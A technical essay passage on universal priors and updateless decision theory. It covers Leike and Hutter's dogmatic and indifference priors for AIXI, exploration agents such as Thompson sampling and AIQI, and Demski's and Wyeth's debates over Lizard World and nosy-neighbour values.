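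### The machine as background knowledge

Searching for an objective reference machine may be a mistake. According to Özkural, Solomonoff found such a machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which Solomonoff thought a learner needs. On this view, a reference machine encodes what its user already knows, so different users should have different machines. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* also treats dependence on the reference machine as useful, because a well-chosen machine reduces the amount of training data a learner needs.

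An example in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes this seem reasonable. Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be number 4. Scott has already seen that the next house is number 5, so he takes more seriously the idea that the numbers follow the primes. Both prefer simple explanations, but they judge this idea differently because Scott knows more.

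For a forecaster, it makes no difference whether such knowledge is part of the machine or part of the data. Özkural writes this as

$$P_{U_1}(x)=P_U(x\mid D),$$

where $D$ is a memory bank of background knowledge, $U$ is a machine without it, and $U_1$ is a machine with it built in. A forecaster who starts with $U$ and then reads $D$ makes the same predictions as one who starts with $U_1$.

Whether data is built into the reference machine or observed later can change an updateless agent's policy. Suppose $D$ contains the 20 bits of evidence for A, and the gap on $U$ is 3 bits. An agent built on $U$ treats $D$ as an observation, so it keeps its original weights and pays. On $U_1$, which has $D$ built in, the gap is 23 bits, so an agent built on that machine refuses. Young observes that conditioning a mixture of machines on data amounts to changing the machine. Designers who build their knowledge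 into the machine have therefore already updated for the agent.

If designers leave that knowledge out, the machine no longer encodes what its users know, and the reply gives no reason to prefer one bare machine to another. They could include only knowledge that doesn't bear on which world is real, such as mathematical facts, but an ideal agent with a universal prior doesn't need it.

Mistakes in the background knowledge also matter more for an updateless agent. If Scott misremembers the house number, he can correct his belief when he reaches the next house. An updateless agent with the same mistake in its machine can observe the true number and respond to it, but it still uses the mistaken weights to decide which losses to accept for the sake of other worlds.

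Designers could instead choose a machine because they endorse the bargains it recommends. This is coherent and fits the view that the weights express how much the agent cares about each world. But someone who prefers one programming language to another is rarely expressing an opinion about A and B, even though the choice may determine whether the agent pays. The designers would therefore have to check the important comparisons themselves, sometimes to within a few bits. The choice of machine would then depend on their judgments about those worlds, not on the universality of the prior.

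## Results on bad universal priors and what they do to optimality claims

In the mugging between two programs, changing the reference machine reversed a single decision, and only because a predictor linked the two worlds. Even without a predictor, the choice of reference machine can determine nearly everything an agent does. Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, constructs universal priors under which AIXI does about as badly as any agent can. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends these results, and it quotes Hutter's claim and rejects it.

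Unlike a forecaster, an agent may never try the actions that would correct a bad prior, and some of its mistakes can be permanent. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it chooses wrongly, nothing it learns later can help. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, states that no agent can have an error bound like the one for prediction, and considers weaker guarantees instead.

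### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. We can modify an ordinary universal machine $U$ into a machine $U'$ that reads $m$ extra bits at the start of every program. If the $t$-th extra bit is 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action at step $t$. It then runs the rest of the program on $U$ with the altered actions.

A universal mixture weights programs as if coin tosses had produced them, so each extra bit is equally likely to flip the agent's action or leave it unchanged. In a lifetime of two steps, whichever two actions the agent takes, the program receives 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probability 1/4 each. The agent may learn from its percepts which of its past actions the machine flipped, but it learns nothing about the next flip. Its actions therefore don't affect the probabilities of its percepts, so every policy has the same value and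 AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. It uses an unusual machine that has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The machine works only for the lifetime it was built for, so if the agent cares about rewards after step $m$, its later actions matter again. A forecaster has a similar problem over a short period. When a program determines the whole sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about $K(x)$ mistakes, but if the shortest such program is longer than $m$ bits, this bound allows a mistake at each of the first $m$ steps.

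### The dogmatic prior

The second construction makes AIXI obey a policy of the designer's choice. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy and $\xi$ any universal mixture. Define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call hell. Now choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form the mixture

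$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The two weights add up to less than one, which the definition of a universal prior allows. Every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so $\xi'$ is still universal.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. Since $\nu_\pi$ and $\xi$ give this history the same probability, Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of $\nu_\pi$

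$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Only disobedience could test the threat, so a history of obedience cancels out of the agent's posterior. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent gives the threat a probability of 0.990 at the start and still does after a billion steps of obedience.

If the agent deviates from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 in the original mixture, so deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Following $\pi$ is worth its value under $\xi$. As long as that value is more than $\varepsilon$, the action $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one. If $\pi$ pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.02 and another lever gives 1, AIXI can keep pulling the first lever forever.

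In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the designer could choose a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would then average 1/3, while a player guessing at random would average 1/2. The threat fails if AIXI expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, because it then has little reward to lose by disobeying. It also fails in the prediction game if AIXI cares only about the next reward. When $\pi$ is about to predict a bit wrongly, AIXI expects roughly zero reward from obeying, so it gives the right answer instead.

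Discounting extends the result to a policy's total value. For any computable $\pi$ and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of $\pi$'s in every environment, including uncomputable ones. To prove this, Leike and Hutter choose a number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. There are finitely many histories up to that point, and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so a single small enough $\varepsilon$ ensures that AIXI follows $\pi$ for all of those steps. If the lifetime is finite, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy.

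### The same theorems for an updateless agent

These worlds contain no predictors, so the proof that updateless and updating agents agree applies to them. The ex ante value of following $\pi$ throughout is

$$\tfrac12 V^{\pi}_{\xi}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\,V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

and a policy that departs from $\pi$ at the first step is worth at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $\pi$ is worth 0.02 under $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these come to 0.0101 and 0.005. An updateless agent with this prior therefore commits itself to obedience before it has seen anything.

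AIXI and an updateless agent could behave differently after an accident. Suppose a fault makes AIXI disobey $\pi$ once, and a positive reward follows. That reward rules out $\nu_\pi$, and from then on AIXI acts on the original mixture. An updateless agent's policy would never reach such a history without a fault, so the agent might go back to obeying $\pi$, unless its designers also required the best policy from every history.

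### How few bits a dogmatic machine needs

A machine may not need to be very contrived to produce such a prior. Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the lengths of the translators between each bad machine and the ordinary machine $U$, omitting a constant in the middle column.

| Prior | Bits for $U$ to imitate the bad machine | Bits for the bad machine to imitate $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)$ | $m$ |
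| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ | $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ |

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of $U$ on $U$ itself. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one when $\varepsilon=0.01$, and 20 bits when $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs descriptions of itself, the policy and $\varepsilon$. A policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

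Requiring short translators in both directions would rule out the indifference prior for a long lifetime, since one of its translators is as long as the lifetime. The requirement is much less effective against a dogmatic prior for a simple policy.

The bias would also be hard to detect from the agent's forecasts. By the invariance theorem, a forecaster who uses the dogmatic machine loses at most about 7 bits in total compared with one who uses $U$. An agent that obeys loses just under one bit over its whole life, because every obedient history has probability $\xi'(h)=\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)$. An agent can therefore predict what it will see about as well as AIXI on an ordinary machine and still act terribly.

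*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a case, which it calls the Gödel prior, where the bad machine needs no extra bits. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, runs a policy only if it can prove that the policy's claimed value is not too high. The bad machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If these axioms are consistent, it never finds one and computes exactly what $U$ computes. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any policy and runs none.

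### Legg-Hutter intelligence

If AIXI can behave like any computable policy, it is unclear in what sense it is the most intelligent agent. The usual answer relies on a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by the reward it earns across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}.$$

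A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its ex ante value under the chosen prior. Without predictors, an updateless agent therefore picks the policy with the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence by its own prior, and AIXI gets the same score. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one world that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

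An AIXI agent that gets the highest possible score under its own prior can score close to the minimum under another prior, $\xi$. This is because some computable policy scores that low under $\xi$, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate that policy.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose AIXI on an ordinary machine starts with action 0, and consider a world where starting with 0 gives reward 0 forever and starting with 1 gives reward 1 forever. If we put 99 percent of the weight on this world and spread the rest over the original mixture, the new prior is still universal. Under it, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with action 1 scores at least 0.99. This world is very easy to describe, so only its weight is contrived.

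The choice of universal prior can also put any computable policy within any given margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that "do nothing" can then be almost the most intelligent policy. It can rank this high while earning little, because the dogmatic prior gives the alternatives such low values that the maximum itself is close to the value of doing nothing.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

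Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this standard does not avoid the problem, although it appears to because it uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had already proved that AIXI meets this standard under any universal prior.

Their proof needs only one world. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then disagree after some history that both can reach. Let $k$ be the step at which they first choose differently there. Construct a world that plays out the percepts of that history whatever the agent does, and then looks at its action at step $k$. If the agent takes $\pi$'s action, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever. Both policies earn the same up to step $k$. After that $\pi$ earns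 everything and $\tilde\pi$ nothing, so with geometric discounting $\pi$ is ahead by

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}=\gamma^{k-1}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policies first differ at step 11, the gap is about 0.35. It is positive for every $k$, which contradicts the assumption that $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well everywhere.

The program for this world needs only one finite history and one action, so the world is computable even when $\pi$ is not. The world also has finitely many states, so restricting the class to fairly simple worlds doesn't make the criterion useful again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random, by rewarding an action that $\pi$ takes more often than $\tilde\pi$ does.

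So an updateless agent can't eliminate any policy by comparing policies world by world. Its choice depends entirely on the weights it gives the worlds, and the dogmatic prior shows how much those weights can distort the choice. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the reference machine.

### Orseau's result holds for every prior

These examples use deliberately bad priors, but an earlier result does not. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal in a certain sense and extended this to any fixed prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof of a later version about asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as the best policy would from the agent's current situation.

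In one example world, an agent can either stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor where it gets no reward until it returns to the start. Later corridors are longer, enough that when the agent enters one at step $t$, at most a fraction $1/t$ of its remaining discounted reward lies beyond the exit.

Suppose a Bayesian agent kept exploring forever. Each time it entered a corridor, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. A Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it is following, so its estimate would also have to shrink towards zero. But every percept has matched this world, so the world's weight has not dropped below its prior weight $w$, and the agent could earn 1/2 in it by staying. The estimate therefore can't fall below $w/2$, so the agent must stop exploring after some step $t_0$.

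A second world is identical up to $t_0$, but after that exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent sees the same percepts as in the first world, so it stays and receives 1/2 at every step forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The argument works for any prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment.

The agent is acting correctly by its own standard. Under its prior, the chance that exploring has become worthwhile is too small to justify the expected loss. An updateless agent would choose the same behaviour in advance.

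### Calling the machines unnatural

Leike and Hutter suggest their machines should count as unnatural, which would at least give people looking for a natural machine some examples to exclude. On an ordinary machine, a program for $\nu_\pi$ has to specify $\pi$ as well as the rest of the world. If this takes 30 extra bits, the world with the threat has about a billionth of the weight of the same world without it, and the threat barely affects the agent's choice.

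This reply is reasonable but incomplete. It needs a test for naturalness that would reject the dogmatic machine, and translator length is a weak test. Young notes that if a natural class of machines exists, it can't allow arbitrary weights on universal machines. Orseau's result would hold even with a perfect test, because it doesn't depend on which machine is chosen.

### Adding exploration

Both problems arise because the agent stops testing its beliefs, so another remedy is to make it explore more than its prior recommends. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter survey several agents that do this in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. One is BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. It calculates the most it could expect to learn by exploring. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls to zero, it explores for long enough to cover most of its discounted future. Otherwise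 it takes one step as AIXI would. A further remedy is to use an optimistic agent, which acts on a favourable hypothesis until the evidence rules it out.

The survey also covers Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best available value goes to zero in every environment in the class. If the predicted rewards in the drawn environment are too high, the agent receives less than predicted and lowers that environment's probability. If they are too low, the agent might never get evidence against them by acting on that environment. But the true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent eventually draws it or one much like it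 and finds the better rewards.

Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent draws something other than the threat about one time in 101. It will then usually disobey $\pi$, and if the threat is false, the first positive reward disproves it. Meulemans and colleagues still recommend this kind of exploration to reduce the damage from a bad prior.

If the threat is true, the same draw sends the agent to hell. The guarantee still holds because every policy then earns zero, so the agent does as well as any policy could. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that asymptotic optimality is a good standard. They add that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Regret is a stricter standard that compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's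 average regret per step goes to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, and with suitable discounting.

### What exploration costs under the prior

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a slot machine example to show how far exploration can make an agent fall short of the ex ante optimum. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always pays 0.95. One of the other 100, each equally likely, pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy is to pull the first lever forever, for an ex ante value of 0.95.

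A Thompson sampler never settles for the first lever. Each environment it might draw has a lever that pays 1, so it tries those levers until it finds the right one. Even if it makes a new draw after every pull, its ex ante value is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}0.9^{\,j-1}\approx 0.10 .$$

The Thompson sampler eventually earns 1 per step, which is more than the first lever pays, so it is asymptotically optimal. Staying with the first lever is the better policy, but it is not asymptotically optimal. Over the first 100 steps, without discounting, the agent that stays with the first lever falls 5 short of the maximum, while the Thompson sampler falls about 50 short.

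The loss is sometimes smaller. If the class of environments includes the universal mixture and the prior puts nearly all its weight on it, a Thompson sampler nearly always draws the mixture and acts as AIXI would. Its ex ante value is then almost the highest possible, but it explores much less often.

An updateless agent could commit to Thompson sampling or BayesExp at the start, but it doesn't because they have lower ex ante values. Its designers could give it a different prior. Another universal prior might remove a dogmatic threat, but Orseau's theorem applies to every universal prior. To guarantee asymptotic optimality, the designers would have to drop some computable worlds, and the prior would no longer be universal. Hutter proved such a guarantee for worlds with finitely many observable states in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further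 ahead as time passes.

The designers could instead change the agent's aim, for example by making it value information for its own sake or requiring it to eventually do well in every world. Either change might be sensible, but the agent would no longer choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior.

### AIQI

The newest agent with a guarantee of this kind is AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026. Unlike AIXI, which models its environment and plans ahead, AIQI is model-free and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action it could take now. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it chooses at random.

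The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, programs that forecast the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. AIQI can't check a forecast until those steps have passed, so it rotates through several mixtures, spaced far enough apart that the outcomes of each one's earlier forecasts are available when its turn comes.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, AIQI meets their conditions if it makes one random choice per 1,000 steps, uses forecasts that reach 66 steps ahead, and rounds those forecasts to 1,000 levels. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this guarantee in every environment when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

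The proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning here that the mixtures include the correct forecast of AIQI's own future rewards. Reflective oracles can supply a class that satisfies this condition. The weights within the class can be arbitrarily lopsided, provided that the correct forecast has positive weight.

Like the other exploring agents, AIQI has difficulty with traps. With two actions and $\tau=0.001$, it takes any given action at random about once in 2,000 steps, so if that action is always available and always fatal, AIQI will eventually take it. Kim and Lee also show that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from data produced by another policy, even where AIXI would succeed.

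AIQI also provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value under the universal mixture eventually. That value is conditional on everything AIQI has seen by then. An updateless agent ranks policies by their value at the start, where early losses count most, and this result does not bound those losses.

### How the claim stands in 2026

Recent statements of AIXI's optimality are more careful than Hutter's in 2005. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, says that AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The second claim is true for every reference machine, including a dogmatic one, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward. An updateless agent uses the same maximization to choose its policy, so the claim restates its rule and can't be a reason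 to adopt it.

*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. Such training could help a learner with a poor prior, but for an updateless agent it would be another way of building evidence into the prior.

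## What unrevised weight on strange worlds does to behaviour

A dogmatic prior misleads updating and updateless agents alike, because an agent that obeys the threat never tests it. For an updateless agent, worlds that its observations have ruled out also keep their prior weight. If something in those worlds responds to the agent's policy, they can keep affecting what it does in this one. Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a broad prior like Solomonoff's contains many of these worlds, and that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably not learn.

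### One coin, many payments

Demski starts with a case that needs no strange worlds. Omega tosses a coin once, and it lands tails. Every week from then on, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

Each payment adds 4,950 dollars to the ex ante value, whether in week 1 or week 100, so an updateless agent pays forever. Over 50 years it pays 260,000 dollars in exchange for 26 million dollars in a different world, even though it has known since the first week that it isn't in that world.

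Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Reactions in the discussion were mixed. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with paying every week. Another commenter thought the case was much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the story mainly convinces people who already share the intuition, and came to prefer another example from the essay, Lizard World.

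### Lizard World

Suppose that, before it observes anything, the agent thinks it may end up either on Earth or in a world ruled by lizards. The lizards value the behaviour of updating agents for its own sake. They work out the agent's whole policy, including what it would do on Earth, and reward it greatly if it acts as an updating agent would. Their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, so they don't penalise the agent for accepting it.

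Let $e$ be the prior weight of Earth, $l$ the weight of Lizard World and $R$ the reward there in dollars. On Earth, Omega offers the usual mugging. As with No-mega, who rewards anyone who would have refused Omega, the agent compares the two offers at their prior weights and refuses when

$$lR>4{,}950\,e.$$

Demski gives Lizard World a probability of one half, so any reward above 4,950 dollars is enough. If the weights come from description length, the required reward doubles with each extra bit needed to describe Lizard World, so a gap of 20 bits requires about 5.2 billion dollars.

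Even if the agent lives on Earth for decades and never sees a lizard interested in decision theory, $e$ and $l$ don't change, so neither does the inequality.

In this example the updateless agent acts like an updating one, which would have refused Omega anyway, so it only loses the advantage for which people recommend updateless choice. Lizards with other tastes could do more harm. If they reward an agent that would burn a 100-dollar bill every week on Earth, burning the money has the higher ex ante value once $l$ times the weekly reward exceeds $100\,e$. An updateless agent may then burn the money every week for life, whereas an updating agent that knows it is on Earth keeps it.

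Demski therefore considers it a large assumption that nothing else in an agent's broad prior bears on a counterfactual mugging. But the agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in.

### How Lizard World differs from an unseen hell

Dai asked whether this problem is special to updateless agents. A Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. This Bayesian would never eat an apple. Demski agreed that updating agents have this problem, but said that updateless agents have both this problem and Lizard World, and that Lizard World is harder to deal with.

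If the world with the apple-hating God and an ordinary world give the same probability to everything people see before they die, updating on what they see never changes the odds between the two worlds. But the match has to be very close for the odds to hold steady. If the religious hypothesis predicts daily life worse by a tenth of a bit per day, it loses over 36 bits in a year, and its odds fall by a factor of nearly 100 billion.

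Lizard World doesn't have to resemble Earth at all. An updating agent on Earth can dismiss it after a single look at its surroundings, but an updateless agent that sees the same things keeps the same weight $l$ on it.

Demski lists three defences that an updating agent has against imaginary heavens and hells. Evidence can lower their probability. A simplicity prior tends either to penalise their extra complexity or to make them predict something testable. Designers can correct the agent's value estimates directly with feedback. None of these defences helps much against $l$. Evidence and feedback both reach the agent as observations, and it already has instructions for what to do after each one.

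A simplicity prior also helps less than one might expect. Demski points out that the lizards could reward updating behaviour in all worlds, so their program wouldn't have to mention Earth. If they cared specifically about conduct on Earth, their program would seem to need a description of Earth, which would make it longer than Earth's own program. A short rule about policies in general might even take fewer bits than Earth's program.

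### Low weights, opposite worlds and bounded rewards

Dai also asked why a good or reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem automatically, by giving such worlds low probabilities. Dai thinks people still have to work out what their priors should contain, and that this is a task for philosophy more than for learning. Demski granted that philosophy and learning are very close.

Anyone who adopts a universal prior has answered Dai's question with a formula that depends only on the length of the program, not on the size of the reward. Changing a reward of $10^{9}$ to $10^{99}$ takes one more digit, or roughly three bits, which divides the weight by about ten and multiplies the reward by $10^{90}$. Low weights therefore give no protection when rewards are unbounded.

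Another commenter thought that the strange worlds might cancel out. If some lizards reward refusal, others may reward payment. Write $l'$ and $R'$ for the weight and reward of the opposite world. The agent then refuses Omega only if

$$lR-l'R'>4{,}950\,e.$$

Demski admitted overstating the problem, but still thought it improbable that everything cancels, and expected imaginary alternatives to outweigh the agent's knowledge of its own world in many situations. The cancellation would have to be very exact. If $lR$ is 1,000 times $4{,}950\,e$, then $l'R'$ has to match $lR$ to within 0.1 percent. If the opposite world offers the same reward but takes one more bit to describe, half of the incentive remains, and the agent refuses. The reference machine determines which of the two worlds has the shorter description.

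A limit on utility helps more. Suppose utility in every world lies between 0 and 1, and accepting Omega's offers is worth $g$ on Earth before the toss. The lizards can offer at most 1, so they can change the agent's choice only if $l>g\,e$. When $g$ is 0.5, they can do this only if Lizard World is less than one bit longer than Earth. When $g$ is 0.001, it can be almost ten bits longer. The limit therefore gives more protection to choices with higher stakes on Earth.

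A limit also weakens lizards who judge conduct in many worlds. If they score a thousand worlds separately, good conduct on Earth earns at most 0.001. Demski notes an exception, in which the lizards reward only agents who refuse every mugging in every world, so the whole reward is at stake on Earth. But to earn that reward, the agent has to give up its gains from muggings in every world, so it obeys only if $lR$ exceeds the weighted sum of those gains.

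### Nosy neighbours

An agent's values can link worlds too. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) illustrates this with designers who have narrowed human values down to two candidates they consider equally likely, puppies and rainbows. They build an updateless machine that will learn within three seconds which is right. It can create 100 units of value with rainbows if people value rainbows, but only 90 with puppies if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

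The machine's best policy depends on whether people's values extend to worlds other than their own.

| Policy | Values cover one's own world only | Values cover both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Whatever people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Whatever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the machine does best by learning what people value and providing it. In the right-hand column, rainbow lovers also count the rainbows in puppy-world, so rainbows everywhere are worth half of 100 + 100. The machine then makes rainbows even after it learns that people love puppies. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor discovered this effect and named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

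Partial nosiness does less damage. Let $n$, between 0 and 1, be the share of its value that a puppy or a rainbow keeps in the other world. Making rainbows everywhere is then worth $50+50n$, while giving people what they value is worth 95 for any $n$. The machine ignores what it has learned only if $n$ is above 0.9. If the designers had thought rainbows 60 percent likely, the threshold would be 0.6.

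Demski doubts that one can simply exclude nosy hypotheses, since human values may well be nosy. A single world can also contain what Demski calls "windows to other worlds". Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics presumably contains a description of both. Anyone who cares what happens in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules) even when nobody runs it already has nosy values. Lizard World involves a similar link between worlds, but through the agent's beliefs about who will reward it.

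cousin_it, in the comments, denied that the machine makes a mistake. If rainbow lovers want rainbows in every world and puppy lovers want puppies in every world, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows are cheaper. Demski accepted this for people whose preferences really are half for rainbows and half for puppies. But if people have one true set of values that they haven't yet identified, a machine that knows those values and ignores them causes an avoidable catastrophe. In the course of the exchange Demski also came to see that cousin_it had a point, because the usual reason for wanting a machine to learn our values assumes that those values are not nosy.

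Their disagreement resembles the one over whether prior weights express beliefs or care.

### Wyeth's case against early commitment

Cole Wyeth makes a more general objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). Wyeth argues that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. Wyeth expects updating agents with reasonable priors to agree eventually, but an updateless agent gives up this remedy to stay consistent with its earlier self.

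Much depends on how early that earlier self is. Wyeth talked with updateless decision theorists for a week and found no agreement among them. On the strongest view, the agent should keep every commitment it would have wanted to make before it existed, when it knew only what pure reason can establish. Wyeth isn't sure that any prior short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe would make this safe. Dai's theory goes further and holds the agent to its early beliefs about mathematics, so an early mistake in those beliefs may leave it following a stupid strategy forever.

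A defender could reply that such an agent does best on average across all mathematically possible worlds. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe those worlds are real. Even if they are, agents that care only about our universe should outcompete agents that spend effort on the others.

Wyeth has since made the same objection from the designers' point of view. An updateless agent with a universal prior sacrifices some value in its designers' universe for the sake of universes they know are not theirs, and its beliefs never merge with theirs however much it observes. Even if the agent became powerful enough to bear this loss, the designers' world would still be worse off for it. Wyeth accepts a common defence of updateless designs, that an updating agent would make itself updateless if it could, but only for the agent's future decisions. Wyeth sees no strong reason for the agent to undo what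 it has already learned. On this view, the designers should let it update at least until it knows more than they do.

This would deal with Lizard World, since the designers know that they live on Earth. But they would lose every bargain about facts that they or the agent had already learned. For example, an agent whose prior contains good evidence that the coin landed tails would refuse to pay Omega.

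As an alternative, Wyeth suggests an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose a policy based on everything it currently knows, roughly the policy-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues. It should do well against predictors that it expects to meet. But if it can rewrite itself freely, it may do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and then it would have many of the problems it was meant to avoid. Wyeth grants this, and adds that nobody should let a new agent modify itself unless they can undo the changes and restart it.

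### Limiting the links between worlds

Other proposals try to keep more of updateless choice. The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes their shared aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a criterion called Learning-UDT. Let $P_0$ be the agent's prior, and let $P_n$ be the result of updating it on the first $n$ observations. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every $n$, there is a time $t_n$ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility under $P_n$.

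For $n=0$, this means that the agent eventually acts as an updateless agent with its original prior, so it gives up consistency in at most some early decisions. For larger $n$, the same decisions must also be right for an updateless agent that starts with more knowledge. The agent can meet both conditions only if the same decisions are eventually best under both $P_0$ and $P_n$. In the weekly mugging with a single coin, this never happens, because paying forever is best under $P_0$ and refusing forever is best under $P_1$, which includes the result of the toss.

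Learning-UDT is thus mainly a restriction on priors. One way to satisfy it is to limit how far the rewards in one world can depend on what the agent does in another. If Omega's offer ended after 100 weeks, or if the lizards checked only the agent's first 100 decisions on Earth, the agent could ignore the other world after that without departing from its original plan.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use another coin in *Understanding Trust* to show how closely an updateless agent's use of evidence follows the predictor's. Omega will ask the agent for 10 dollars if the coin lands heads, and will pay the agent 100 dollars if the coin lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. All biases of the coin are equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses.

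If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when it puts the probability of heads below 10/11. After ten practice heads its estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. Now suppose Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays on tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the money. A policy of paying after ten heads now raises the chance of a prize in worlds where the practice tosses went differently. Because the average coin is fair, this is worth 50 dollars for each such case, against an expected cost of about 9, so the agent pays whatever the practice tosses suggested. The lizards treat anything the agent has seen on Earth in the same way, so the agent has to as well.

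If designers limit the links, the agent stays consistent with its own prior, but the prior is no longer universal because it excludes computable worlds in which the links go on forever. The imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says that Demski is advising people to be delusional unless there is reason to think that reality contains such a limit. Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid endless muggings or Lizard Worlds, but replies that learning theorists often assume an environment contains no deadly traps, even though nobody believes this of the real world, because exploring may not be rational otherwise. Demski also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links at a time, which might supply the limit without designers having to impose it.

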